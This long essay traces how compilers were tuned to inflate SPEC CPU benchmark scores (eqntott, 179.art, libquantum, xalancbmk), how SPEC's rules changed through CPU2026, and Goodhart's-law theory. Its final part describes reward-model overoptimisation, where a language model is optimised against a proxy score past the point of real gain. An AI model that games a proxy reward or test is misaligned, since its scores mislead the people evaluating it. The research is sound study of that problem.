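SPEC carried eqntott over from its 1989 suite to its 1992 suite, although people already knew that the program spent most of its time in very little code. SPEC kept it because nobody could see an optimisation that would trivialise it. Eqntott builds truth tables, and most of that work is sorting. *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence* (Weicker, 1995) reports that one small function, which compares two entries, took 79% to 85% of the program's time. Weicker, who wrote Dhrystone, was by then representing the computer maker Siemens Nixdorf at SPEC.

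The function compares two entries, each a list of 16-bit numbers. It goes through the lists in step, treats every 2 as a 0, and stops at the first place where they differ. Processors of the time worked most efficiently on 32 bits, so half of each register went unused. The tests inside the loop were also slow, because each was a branch that could disrupt the pipeline.

Some compiler engineers duplicated the body of the loop so that it branched back less often, a common technique that helps most programs with loops. Some added a test that skipped to the next pair when the two numbers were equal. The most effective change loaded two 16-bit numbers at once as a single 32-bit quantity, or four at once on a 64-bit chip. If two of these larger quantities match, all the numbers inside them match, so the program needs to compare individual numbers only when the larger quantities differ.

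Digital Equipment Corporation was apparently the first to use this method in published scores, because its Alpha chips were slow at 16-bit operations. Intel followed in the autumn of 1995. According to Intel (1996), the change raised its score on the 1992 integer suite by 15% to 18%. That suite had six programs, so eqntott must have become 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast.

SPEC (1995) published a typical result in which a 166 MHz Pentium Pro, tested by Intel in October, ran eqntott in 1.5 seconds. According to figures in Case, the Sun workstation that SPEC chose as the reference machine for its 1995 suite took 17.6 seconds.

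| Program | Time (seconds) | SPEC ratio |
|---|---|---|
| espresso (simplifies logic circuits) | 11.8 | 192 |
| li | 19.3 | 322 |
| eqntott | 1.5 | 733 |
| compress (compresses text) | 16.3 | 170 |
| sc (a spreadsheet) | 5.9 | 768 |
| gcc | 26.4 | 207 |
| Overall score | | 327 |

Part of Intel's gain on eqntott came from a compiler error. Engineers at Motorola, which made competing chips, thought the score suspiciously high and investigated. Intel gave them the compiled program, and they found the fault. Microprocessor Report, a trade newsletter, explained in January 1996 that Intel's compiler had left out operations the function needed. SPEC's output check missed the error because the faulty code still produced the right answer with SPEC's input data, though it could have produced a wrong one with other data.

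On 5 January 1996 Intel announced that it had overstated its integer scores by about 10% and promised corrected figures within ten days. The correction covered the new Pentium Pro and results reported since 1 September for Pentium processors of 100 MHz and above. If the 10% applied equally to the machine in the table, its score should have been about 297. Intel blamed a bug in a test version of the compiler and apologised. *Microprocessor Report* also thought the error was inadvertent.

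A 10% overstatement across six programs means that the bug inflated eqntott's speed by a factor of nearly 1.8. Correct code would still have run eqntott perhaps 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as the old compiler's code did, for an overall gain of 5% to 7%. The harder question was whether other programs would benefit too.

Andy Glew, an Intel engineer who believed he was the first at the company to write the optimisation, argued that it did. In *EQNTOTT Vectors of 16 bit Numbers* (Glew, 1995), a reply to critics two months before the correction, he called the method general because any program that works through lists of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers could use it. Such lists are common in image processing. He considered some of the compiler's earlier changes to eqntott much dirtier, because they put tests in an order that nobody could have justified without measuring that program. But when asked about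 Microsoft Word, Glew conceded that the optimisation probably would not help it right away.

Mashey, who then worked for the workstation maker Silicon Graphics, another of Intel's competitors, disagreed. He had no objection to a compiler that combined small numbers wherever it found them, but everything he had seen suggested that compilers were looking for an exact match to a few lines of eqntott. Cliff Click, who worked at Motorola, defended the general method against Mashey but agreed that compiler writers generally matched a pattern very close to the eqntott code and left everything else alone, because the general version was hard to build safely. *Microprocessor Report* similarly described Intel's version as searching for sequences unique to the program and replacing them with hand-written instructions.

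Glew was right that the idea was general, but his critics were probably right that compilers applied it narrowly. Only the critics' point matters to a buyer, who gains nothing from an optimisation that the compiler could have applied to other programs but didn't.

Experts disagreed on whether the practice broke the rules. *Microprocessor Report* considered it legal and widespread. Weicker quoted a SPEC rule against software designed specifically for its benchmarks, and wrote that a compiler that merely recognised SPEC's code and fetched a prepared answer was inconsistent with fair benchmarking. SPEC's members differed over whether the organisation should rule on individual optimisations.

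Weicker also warned against treating a high ratio alone as proof that a compiler had been tuned to a benchmark, and the Pentium Pro's results support his warning. The spreadsheet program, sc, had an even higher ratio than eqntott. Case reported that compiler writers were also targeting espresso, yet its ratio was among the lowest of the six. Weicker proposed testing instead whether the compiler still produced correct code for other programs and whether it also sped up programs similar but not identical to the benchmark.

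Christopher Glaeser of the compiler-testing company Nullstone wrote tests of this kind, near-copies of eqntott that let an engineer compare the code a compiler produced for them with the code it produced for the original. After Intel's correction, Glaeser (1996) announced two more in *EQNTOTT-specific optimizers revisited*. One used a wider range of input values than SPEC's data, to catch compilers that assumed a narrow range. The other moved the lists to different positions in memory.

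SPEC had already left eqntott out of its 1995 suite by the time Intel corrected its scores. Compiler tuning was one reason. Another was that the fastest machines finished the program in about three seconds, so a timing error of a quarter of a second changed the ratio noticeably. SPEC could not find input that would make it run longer. Weicker added that SPEC might have dropped eqntott from the 1992 suite if a replacement had not been on the way.

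The faulty compiler was a beta version, and Intel's statement assured customers that the bug did not affect the performance of any application. This also meant that no application had received the published gain. Mashey asked publicly how many developers used Intel's reference compilers for real software, since a score obtained with a compiler that hardly anyone uses does not show the performance most users get.

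### 179.art

SPEC's 2000 suite included 179.art, a neural network that searches a thermal image for objects it has been trained to recognise. The program stores its data in a long list of records, one for each simulated neuron, each with eight values. Many of its loops need only one of those values, but a processor fetches memory in blocks, so it loads the whole record and the cache fills up with values the loop doesn't use.

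A compiler can fix this by storing the first value of every neuron in one list, the second in another, and so on, so that everything the processor fetches is useful. This is riskier than reordering a calculation, because a program in C, the language of 179.art, may find its data by calculating addresses. The compiler has to prove that no part of the program depends on the old arrangement.

In 2001, Sun Microsystems published results in which 179.art ran several times as fast as it had with the company's earlier compiler. A fivefold gain on one of 14 programs would add 12% to the floating-point score. Other programs with large lists of records could also benefit if the compiler could complete the proof for them, but this is much harder for a big commercial program than for a short one like art.

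Sun's competitors saw the new ratio in the published results, and an argument followed under the title *Has Sun broken SPECfp2k?* on comp.arch, an internet discussion group for computer designers. One contributor pointed out that some compilers for older supercomputers already rearranged arrays that a program read in the wrong order, though few real programs still needed this.

John McCalpin, an engineer at IBM, gave the best explanation of why the line is hard to draw when he wrote about swim, another program in the same suite. Swim simulates shallow water, and one of its loops adds up three arrays so that the user can check on the simulation. The loop reads the arrays in an order that uses the cache poorly. This hardly mattered in the 1995 suite, where the loop ran once in about 800 steps, but in the 2000 suite it ran at every step. SPEC's version also had an extra line that kept many compilers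 from reversing the order. As a result, most machines with caches ran swim at least twice as slowly.

A customer with this program would have corrected the source code in a few minutes. SPEC does not allow that, so IBM's compiler engineers spent a long time making the compiler recognise that reversing the order was still safe. McCalpin (2001), in *Has Sun broken SPECfp2k?*, asked how many variants of the extra line a compiler must handle before the optimisation counts as general, but he had no answer. In his account, the rule against changing the source code created both the problem and a laborious solution that no customer needed.

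SPEC let the results for 179.art stand and kept the program in the suite, but left it out of the next suite, in 2006.

### 462.libquantum

Of the 12 programs in the 2006 integer suite, 462.libquantum came to have the most distorted scores. It simulates a quantum computer factoring a number. The program stores the state of the simulated machine as a very long list of records, each with a label and a numerical weight. At each step it goes through the entire list, often changing a single bit in some of the labels.

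Two compiler changes suited the program exceptionally well. The first split the records to put the labels in their own list, which halved the memory traffic for every step that did not need the weights. The second then divided that list among all the processor's cores, which was possible because changing one label does not affect the next. SPEC's rules permitted such automatic parallel execution as long as the compiler did it without changes to the source code.

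On server processors with many cores, libquantum's ratio eventually reached the thousands, while most of the other programs' ratios stayed below a hundred. If one program's ratio rises from 50 to 5,000 and the other 11 stay the same, the geometric mean of the 12 rises by 47%. The rest of the integer suite gained little because its programs do not consist of long loops over independent items. Some scientific programs do consist of such loops, so their users could get real gains from the same compilers.

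The parallel execution caused a problem that matrix300 had not. SPEC designed this score to show how quickly a computer finishes one task, and readers used it to compare the speed of individual cores. Mashey had objected to mixing parallel execution into such a score in 1996, when two-processor workstations were new. He imagined a dual-processor machine with a score of 20. Its processors might each score 20 alone, with a compiler that had not tried to share the work between them, or each score 11 alone, with a compiler that had shared it almost perfectly. The first machine is nearly twice as good for someone who wants to run two separate jobs, but both have the same overall score.

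Each published result showed whether the compiler had used automatic parallel execution and what libquantum's individual ratio was, so careful readers excluded the program when comparing processor cores. SPEC did not withdraw the results, but it replaced libquantum in its next suite, released in 2017.

### 523.xalancbmk

The first of these cases in which SPEC ruled against the compiler involved 523.xalancbmk, a program in the 2017 suite that converts documents from XML, a text format for structured data, into web pages. In 2024 SPEC ruled that versions of an Intel compiler had made a narrowly applicable change based on advance knowledge of the program's code and input data. SPEC did not publish the details of the change or quantify the gain.

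The effect is still visible in the published results. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares two servers, each with two 60-core Intel processors. The Hewlett Packard Enterprise server has the older Xeon Platinum 8490H and uses the compiler that SPEC objected to. The Dell server has the newer Platinum 8580, which has a higher clock speed and almost the same core design, and uses a later compiler without the optimisation. As expected, the newer chips are faster on all ten programs except xalancbmk.

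This comparison is weaker evidence than IBM's figures for matrix300 because the machines differ as well as the compilers. Measuring the gain would require testing both compilers on one machine. Still, nothing about the newer chips would explain why they do badly on one program and better on all the others. The suite has ten programs, so doubling xalancbmk's speed would add 7% to the overall score, which can be enough to change which of two competing servers ranks higher.

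SPEC explained the ruling in a note attached to more than 2,600 published results, and it stopped publishing new results that used the optimisation. The old scores remain available for reference, and the program stayed in the suite.

In both the xalancbmk and matrix300 cases, one program's score rose sharply while most of the others gained little or nothing. The matrix300 gain was probably larger, so judging by size alone would have condemned IBM and perhaps cleared Intel. But the matrix300 gain came from cache blocking, which depends only on the size of the matrices and the cache, and so works on any program that multiplies large matrices, including programs its inventors never saw. According to SPEC, the change to xalancbmk depended on knowing what was in the test.

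SPEC removed matrix300 because the program gave too much weight to a real improvement, and it marked the xalancbmk results because the improvement hardly existed outside the test. For many buyers, this distinction made no practical difference. A company that never multiplied large matrices gained as little from IBM's real ninefold improvement as it would have from a trick, and it could learn this only by looking at the other nine programs.

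## How SPEC changed its rules, 1989 to 2026

SPEC wrote many of its rules in response to particular ways of raising scores without making customers' programs faster. Since 1989 it has released seven generations of its processor suites, and its members have tightened the rules on compilers, abandoned one that was awkward to apply, and replaced most of the benchmark programs. The 2026 rules include a numerical test of whether an optimisation is useful outside the suite.

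### What the founders agreed on

Before SPEC, manufacturers published many measurements, but customers could rarely compare them. *A Retrospective Look at SPEC Benchmarking* (Henning, 2022), by an Oracle engineer who was secretary of SPEC's CPU subcommittee, describes a 164-page performance guide that one manufacturer produced in 1985. Ten pages compared the instruction timings of seven of its own processor models, using a test that outsiders could not obtain. Other pages gave results for supposedly industry-standard programs, several of which the company had altered. Two programs finished in zero seconds because the compiler had removed their dead code.

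In 1988 four competing computer makers (Hewlett-Packard, Sun, Apollo and MIPS) began to develop a common set of tests, with the trade newspaper *Electronic Engineering Times* as sponsor. SPEC was incorporated in California on 14 November of that year (SPEC, 2024). Its slogan was that "an ounce of honest data is worth a pound of marketing hype".

SPEC's founders wanted every company to compile the same source code from real applications and run it on the same input. SPEC's tools would check the output, testers would disclose the full conditions of each test, and member companies would review one another's results. Henning notes that Dhrystone, the small benchmark that compilers had made unreliable, also had written rules but no way to enforce them.

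Getting the same code to run on every member's machines took a lot of work. Engineers from the member companies met for five-day workshops, called bench-a-thons, to remove whatever tied a program to one system. They also had their employers' interests in mind. According to Dixit, one question members struggled with was which workload would show a particular system in the best light.

By 1995, 23 manufacturers had published results for the suite. For the 1992 suites, SPEC stopped combining integer and floating-point programs into one score, because six of the ten programs in the 1989 suite were floating-point and the extreme ratios on matrix300 had raised the combined score. Henning also concludes from the 1989 suite that programs should read their input data at run time, because the compiler had access to all the data in some of them.

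### Base and peak

Under the 1992 suites, manufacturers could still choose compiler options, the settings that control how a compiler translates a program. By late 1993 one manufacturer was setting 18 options for a single program and using a different combination for each of the suites' 20 programs. Some manufacturers used options that named individual routines in a benchmark and told the compiler how to treat them. Others used options that told the compiler to assume facts about the program that it had not checked, and the same options could make another program crash. Most customers chose the highest general setting that worked, so they got less speed than the published scores implied.

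SPEC responded by defining two ways of building the programs. In a base build, the tester uses one set of options for all the programs in a suite that share a programming language. In a peak build, the tester may choose options separately for each program. A base score is closer to what a customer gets without tuning, while a peak score is closer to what a patient expert can get. A buyer can also compare the two scores, since a large gap means the machine needs careful tuning to perform at its best.

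SPEC's members nearly defeated the reform. Tech Monitor reported that SPEC had adopted parts of a Hewlett-Packard proposal to require a baseline score with every peak score. SPEC issued the baseline rules in the summer of 1994, but then decided that companies only had to make the baseline scores available. At the end of the year, according to Tech Monitor, the newsletter *Benchpress* had not found any manufacturer that included them in its press releases. SPEC says the baseline rules were meant to keep "esoteric compiler technology" out of a generally applicable benchmark, but they did not do so while reporting was voluntary.

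With the 1995 suites, SPEC made base scores mandatory and peak scores optional, and it has kept that arrangement. It also tightened the rules for both base and peak builds.

| Practice | Where the 1995 rules allowed it | Where the 2026 rules allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Different options for each program | Peak only | Peak only |
| More than four optimisation options | Peak only | Base and peak |
| Options that name a benchmark's files, variables or routines | Nowhere | Nowhere |
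| Options that assert unchecked facts about a program | Peak only | Peak only |
| Options that change the size of data types | Nowhere, with minor exceptions | Nowhere, with minor exceptions |
| Profile-guided compilation | Base and peak | Peak only |

The ban on names is the simplest of these rules. An option that contains the name of a routine in eqntott can help only eqntott. SPEC (1994) also stopped testers from using a routine's name to replace the routine with a ready-made library version, except for a few standard routines. In the rules for its 2000 suites, SPEC (2006) extended the ban to identifiers that select among alternative passages of source code, which a tester could otherwise have defined on the command line to pick a faster version.

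The limit of four options was less successful. SPEC's *What's New for the CPU95 Benchmarks* calls it a "known arbitrary cut-off", chosen to discourage long and obscure lists of settings. SPEC then had to define what counted as one option, ruling, for example, that an option followed by a list of three optimisations counted as three. The rules for the 2000 suites needed 14 subsections on counting, including separate ones for hidden options and for choices made when installing the compiler. The limit also gave compiler writers a reason to put more optimisations behind each option. SPEC later dropped it but kept the more important requirement that all programs in the same language get the same options.

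From 1995, SPEC also required testers to build and run the programs with its tools, which take the median of at least three runs. Under the earlier rules, a company could build a program by hand or quote its fastest run out of many. In 2026, a tester may instead run each program twice, and the tools then use the slower time.

The rules for base builds restrict the options a tester sets, but a compiler can still recognise a benchmark's code under an ordinary option. In 1995 SPEC therefore required that an optimisation generate correct code and improve performance for a class of programs larger than its own suites. The rule did not specify how large the class or the improvement had to be. SPEC admitted that it was sometimes hard to tell a legitimate optimisation from one aimed at its benchmarks.

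### Compilers and systems that learn from a run

In profile-guided compilation, the tester builds the program, does a trial run on sample data and records which parts the program uses most and which way its branches usually go. The compiler then uses this record to build the program again. Software companies use the technique too, but it would be easy to abuse on a benchmark, because a trial run on the same data as the timed run would show exactly how the program behaves on that data.

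SPEC guards against this by supplying separate training data and forbidding testers to make the profile from the data used in the timed run. According to Case, the training run typically took a tenth to an eighth as long as the timed one. SPEC at first allowed the technique in base builds, then moved it to peak with the 2006 suites and expressly banned it from base in the 2017 rules. The change fits the purpose of a base score, which is to represent users who do not want to develop training data and build everything twice.

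A similar problem arises with processors and operating systems that adapt to a program while it runs. SPEC considers this useful and allows it even in base. But its tools run each program several times on identical data, so a system that kept information from one run to the next could get faster each time. In SPEC's extreme example, the system recognises both the program and its input and simply prints the answer.

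The 2026 rules let a system adapt during a run but forbid it to carry over information about a particular program. SPEC illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish. Some of the processor's branch predictions may remain from one run to the next, which is acceptable if the processor does not track which program they came from. A system breaks the rule if it identifies Stockfish by its file name, size or checksum and uses information saved from an earlier run.

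SPEC also restricts when compilers may divide a program among several processor cores, a practice that had made libquantum's scores hard to interpret. Under the 2017 and 2026 rules, compilers may do this in the SPECspeed suites, which time one task at a time, but not in the SPECrate suites, which run several copies of a program at once and measure how much work the machine completes.

### Larger programs and new suites

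The best protection against tuning to a small piece of code is to use programs that no single piece dominates. Eqntott, which was only about 3,500 lines long, had a dominant piece. For the 1995 suites, SPEC's selection criteria favoured complete applications that used more memory, ran longer and gave compilers fewer easy targets. Even the fastest of the new programs took more than 20 minutes on the reference machine, while eqntott had taken about 18 seconds.

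Program size alone does not reliably show whether SPEC met these aims. The 1995 floating-point suite still included a 190-line mesh-generation program. In the 2026 suites, the compiler GCC has about 3.8 million lines, but one fluid-dynamics program has only about a thousand. Such a small program may represent its field well, since some scientific codes spend nearly all their time in a few loops, but compiler writers can still target it more easily than a large one.

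SPEC's broader defence is to replace the whole suite. In *Fading Into The Sunset*, Reilly (1996) gave several reasons for retiring the 1992 suites. Applications had grown, and some test programs finished in under five seconds, so small timing errors mattered. Reilly, who worked at Intel, also wanted to give manufacturers "a moving target". If the programs change periodically, an optimisation that works on only one of them soon loses its value, while a general improvement carries over to the next suite.

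For this to work, SPEC has to replace the programs before manufacturers have had long to exploit them. The intervals have instead grown.

| Suites | Release | Years until the next release | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC89 | October 1989 | 2.3 | more than 150 |
| CPU92 | January 1992 | 3.6 | 958 |
| CPU95 | August 1995 | 4.3 | 2,574 |
| CPU2000 | December 1999 | between 6 and 7 | 7,654 |
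| CPU2006 | 2006 | about 11 | 48,381 |
| CPU2017 | June 2017 | 8.9 | more than 51,000 by April 2026 |
| CPU2026 | May 2026 | | |

SPEC had hoped to replace its 1995 suites sooner. In April 1996, *SPEC CPU Benchmarks* (Gray, 1996) called for programs for a suite to be named CPU98, but SPEC did not release a successor until the end of 1999.

Henning's retrospective explains much of the eleven-year gap before CPU2017. The committee considered programs that divided work among processor cores in five different ways, and its members argued continually about which to support. They also had not agreed on limits for running time or memory, or even on how to measure them. One contributor submitted 17 programs as highly portable after testing them on several kinds of hardware, but with only one compiler and one operating system. Another offered 11 small programs, none of which were included in the final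 suite.

SPEC found other problems late. Several candidates had no way of checking their output, so SPEC developed a tool that compares images by similarity. Near the end, a licence review found a file marked as AT&T's unpublished proprietary code, which SPEC had to replace. Some candidates did not measure what their contributors expected. A recurring example was a library with hundreds of functions whose test data used only two.

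Henning also concluded that subjective criteria were inevitable and that SPEC should make them explicit early. One member might want a well-known application, another modern code, and a third a program that challenged compilers, and no measurement can settle which of these matters most. For the next suite, SPEC specified running time, memory and methods of parallel execution in advance, reviewed licences early, and set both objective and subjective criteria for each step.

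The new procedure produced good candidates. Of the 33 programs that entered the public search, 24 reached the final suites. Counting other sources, SPEC (2026) considered more than 70 applications and turned 38 of them into 52 benchmarks. But the suites still weren't released until 5 May 2026, more than three and a half years after the September 2022 deadline for entries.

Replacing a suite slowly makes its scores less reliable. Libquantum stayed in the current integer suite until 2017, long after buyers had reason to disregard its ratio. But each new suite cuts buyers off from a large collection of comparable results, because the programs, data and rules all differ and SPEC offers no formula for converting old scores to new ones. SPEC says the wide use of CPU2017 was one reason it found it hard to name a date for the successor.

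Once a new suite is out, SPEC retires the old one quickly to stop manufacturers from quoting whichever score looks better. It took 11 months to retire CPU92 and planned to take six for CPU2017. Three months after the release of CPU2026, anyone submitting a CPU2017 result to SPEC's website had to supply a CPU2026 result with it. After six months, SPEC would accept no more CPU2017 results. It retired the CPU2017 suites on 17 November 2026, 12 days after that deadline. Companies may still publish CPU2017 scores elsewhere if they state plainly that SPEC has retired the suites, and they may use the scores internally however they like.

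### The 2026 rule on benchmark specials

A new suite gives compiler writers new programs to tune for, so SPEC still needs a way to judge individual optimisations. SPEC CPU2026 rule 1.4.2 bans what SPEC calls a benchmark special, a performance method tuned so artificially or narrowly to a SPEC benchmark that it "does not reasonably apply to independently written, real-world program code segments". The definition also covers "magic numbers", which are fixed values inside the method, such as the largest loop it will handle.

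For a compiler, a performance method means a single optimisation plus the checks that determine whether it is safe and worthwhile, so a company cannot defend a narrow optimisation by bundling it with a useful one. A real-world program is widely used, production-quality software that does meaningful work for a business, government, university or other user. A code segment can be all or any part of such a program.

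SPEC provides four tests, A to D. It describes A and B as objective and C and D as subjective.

Under Test A, a method is a benchmark special if it recognises a benchmark by SPEC-specific information, such as a name or file path. It is also one if the compiler contains part of the benchmark's source code, its input or output, or the compiler's own intermediate version of the program, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation. Testers may still experiment to find the best compiler options, and a method may check properties of the hardware while the program runs.

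Test B clears a method that speeds up other software. The method must take effect on at least one independently written, real-world code segment and make it more than 1.75% faster. The tester compares the median of ten runs with the method on against the median of ten with it off. The threshold and the repeated runs make it harder to pass off random variation as a gain. A method that fails test B is not automatically a benchmark special.

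Test C lists three signs that a method is a special: its preconditions are too specific for real programs to meet, it is unlikely to trigger and work in them, or it is too specific to make them faster.

Test D lists five signs that it is not:

- The method applies broadly to a common class of real programs, even if the best settings vary.
- It works on significantly different pieces of code, including other SPEC programs.
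- Any program gains more than 1.75%, measured in the same way as for test B. A real program is the strongest evidence, and a demonstration test written to investigate the method is the weakest.
- For each magic number, a similar value is close to the best one for at least one real program.
- The developers of a "community" compiler, as SPEC's rules define that category, have accepted the method.

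The committee turns to C and D only when A and B do not settle the matter.

| Test A demonstrated? | Test B demonstrated? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Benchmark special |
| No | Yes | Not a benchmark special |
| Yes | Yes | Committee weighs C and D |
| No | No | Committee weighs C and D |

SPEC may also review edge cases where these tests conflict with the definition. To prevent staged evidence, it must be able to inspect the source code, build scripts and inputs of any program used as evidence. For tests C and D, nobody may alter a real program to resemble a SPEC benchmark. Anyone testing part of a program must use data that the program itself produces from an input.

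An invented case shows how the tests work together. Suppose a program in the suite decodes weather maps and often looks up values in a table with 48 entries. A compiler team finds a way to keep the table in the processor's registers, its fastest storage. The optimisation makes the program 25% faster, but it applies only to tables of up to 48 entries, in loops that process exactly 4,096 bytes.

A competitor complains that both numbers must have come from the benchmark. The compiler contains none of the benchmark's code and does not check for its name, and the team replies that other programs also use small tables and 4,096-byte blocks. The competitor cannot show that the numbers could only have come from SPEC, so it has not demonstrated test A.

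For test B, the team chooses a widely used audio encoder written by people unconnected with the suite. The median time is 100.0 seconds with the optimisation off and 98.9 seconds with it on, a gain of 1.1%. To pass, the time with the optimisation on would have to be below about 98.3 seconds. Neither objective test has settled the case, so the committee moves on to C and D.

Under test C, the competitor argues that few real loops process exactly 4,096 bytes. Under test D, the team presents a small demonstration test that runs 6% faster but cannot find a real program for which a limit near 48 entries works best. The committee could reasonably rule either way, though the arbitrary numbers would count against the team.

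Suppose the team removes the block-size condition and raises the limit to 64 entries, the most the registers can hold. More of the encoder's loops then qualify, and its median time falls to 97.5 seconds, so the dispute has given the encoder's users a real gain of 2.6%. Test B is now demonstrated and test A is not, so the method complies.

But the map program's 25% gain still counts in full, even though the best evidence from elsewhere is a 2.6% gain. Test B shows that an optimisation has some use outside the suite, but a buyer cannot infer from it that other programs will gain as much as the benchmark did. The threshold is also easier to meet than it looks, because the evidence may come from part of a program. If that part takes a tenth of the running time, making it 2% faster cuts the program's total running time by only about 0.2%.

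### Enforcement by competitors

SPEC has no independent auditor for its CPU results. It assumes that testers are honest, and relies on disclosure and on other companies' ability to reproduce the results. The relevant committee reviews each score before SPEC publishes it on its website. Companies may publish scores elsewhere without this review, but they must follow the same rules.

Any SPEC member can then ask for the complete data file behind a score, and the company must make it available to interested members within ten working days. The file becomes public information. In SPEC's example, a company advertises a score of 1,000. A competitor obtains the file, finds that the machine used 50 chips, and can announce that its own machine scores 999 with 25 chips.

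If a result appears to break the rules, SPEC can investigate and require a new run, or require the company to make an optimisation more general. It can also change the suite by removing a program, altering its code or data, or recalculating old scores. The 1995 rules already let SPEC remove a program and rename the score so that readers would not confuse the old and new versions.

Competitors have a motive to check each other's results, and they often have the expertise to read each other's compiled code, as Motorola's engineers did when they found the fault in Intel's eqntott result. But they also write the rules. All 11 companies on the CPU committee in 2026, including Intel, AMD, Arm, NVIDIA and Dell, design or sell processors or computers. Universities can take part and earn votes on committees, but those that join as associates cannot vote in general membership elections. A company can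 gain from a strict ruling against a rival but lose from the same ruling when its own compiler comes up for review. When most members benefit from a lax rule, as they did when baseline scores were optional, those members have little reason to complain.

Tests C and D leave the most room for such interests. Weicker had already acknowledged in 1995 that choosing benchmarks was unavoidably subjective, and deciding whether a precondition is "so specific" that real programs would not meet it requires the same kind of judgement. The SPEC steering committee hears appeals, but its members also come from SPEC's member organisations.

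SPEC does not appear to have published a ruling under rule 1.4.2 in the suites' first seven months. One could still exist in the notes to individual results, where SPEC explained its 2024 decision on xalancbmk. Without a published ruling, compiler writers have the 1.75% threshold but no example of how the committee weighs the evidence when tests A and B do not settle a case.

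## Theory: why optimising a score weakens it as a measure

SPEC dealt with inflated scores case by case. Economists, social scientists and machine-learning researchers have asked more generally why trying to raise a score makes it a worse measure, and some of their answers are precise enough to calculate with.

### Goodhart and Campbell

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank usually chose the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had targeted. He told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of his own account,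 he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target.

Goodhart's evidence was that the measures of money chosen as targets did worse than the others. The oil shock of 1973–74 could have upset every measure, but it would not explain that difference. Similar reasoning pointed to the compiler in the xalancbmk case, where one program's result moved in the opposite direction from all the others.

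The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes in the 1970s. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples came from Texarkana, where contractors taught disadvantaged pupils and earned more if the pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific test questions, then argued that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators under normal teaching, but not once teachers aimed to raise the scores.

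### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. The simplest, which they call regressional, arises because any imperfect score reflects both ability and something else, so the highest scorers tend to be above average in both. A company that picks the top model out of fifty on a coding test will, on average, pick one that is good at coding and was also lucky in the choice of tasks.

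In the extremal case, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Among the Pentium 4s that Intel sold in 2001, chips with higher clock speeds ran programs faster, but raising the clock speed further by lengthening the pipeline would eventually have made programs run slower.

Causal failures occur when someone raises the score in a way that does not advance the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, and the pupils' scores on two different tests will then probably agree less than before. Similarly, an AI developer can drill a model in multiple-choice questions, which can raise its score without adding to its knowledge.

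In the adversarial case, another party has its own goals. SPEC wanted scores that would help buyers, but manufacturers wanted scores that would sell computers, and Intel's compiler change for xalancbmk served the manufacturers' goal. Campbell's law also falls under this case.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional case does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The first objection is historically fair, because the relationship between money and inflation changed under pressure, whereas picking the top scorer on a noisy test doesn't change the test. But the regressional case is worth keeping because it shows how much we should expect a high score to overstate capability even before anyone has tuned anything.

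### A model of score and ability

Suppose that each system's score is the sum of its ability and a test-specific advantage, which covers everything that helps on this test and nowhere else. Suppose also that the two are independent and follow normal distributions. Readers see only the score. If one system scores a point higher than another, the expected difference in ability is

var(ability) ÷ [var(ability) + var(advantage)]

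where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The table applies the formula to a wide field of systems and to a group of similar top systems. Its last row assumes a second test of the same ability, with an independent advantage of the same spread.

| | Wide field | Similar top systems |
|---|---|---|
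| Standard deviation of ability | 10 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of advantage | 5 | 5 |
| Expected ability per extra point of score | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Chance that a system 5 points ahead is the more able one | 74% | 64% |
| Correlation between scores on two such tests | 0.80 | 0.26 |

The test is equally good in both columns. Its scores are less informative about the top systems only because those systems differ less in ability, so the same spread of advantage accounts for more of the gap between their scores.

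The model's biggest omission is that developers choose where to spend their effort. Suppose a team can add either one point of ability or four points of advantage in a month. If its employer cares about the score, the team will choose the advantage, and its score will rise four points with no gain in ability. The figure of 0.80 would still be correct for the earlier systems, but it describes differences between systems at one time, so a buyer cannot use it to predict how much ability the next rise in score will bring. If many teams make this choice to different degrees, the spread of advantage also grows. Raising its standard deviation from 5 to 10 in the wide field cuts the expected ability per point of score from 0.80 to 0.50.

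The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a company with skilled engineers may be good at both building models and tuning them to tests. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses the problem formally without assuming independence.

The normal distribution also makes very large advantages extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how often large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur. If they are common enough, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge discrepancy than from great ability. The paper distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does not advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Processor benchmarks have produced large discrepancies, such as the one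 in IBM's ratio on matrix300.

### An experiment in over-optimisation

In the normal model, a higher score means higher expected ability, however far the score rises. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that real optimisation can go past a peak, after which results get worse even as the score keeps rising. They studied reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

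Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers replaced the people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They kept a tenth of the pairs for checking and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the large one. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model's score and recorded both that score and the gold reward.

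They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the imitation selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model to increase its reward. They measured the amount of optimisation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of the answers before and after optimisation. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

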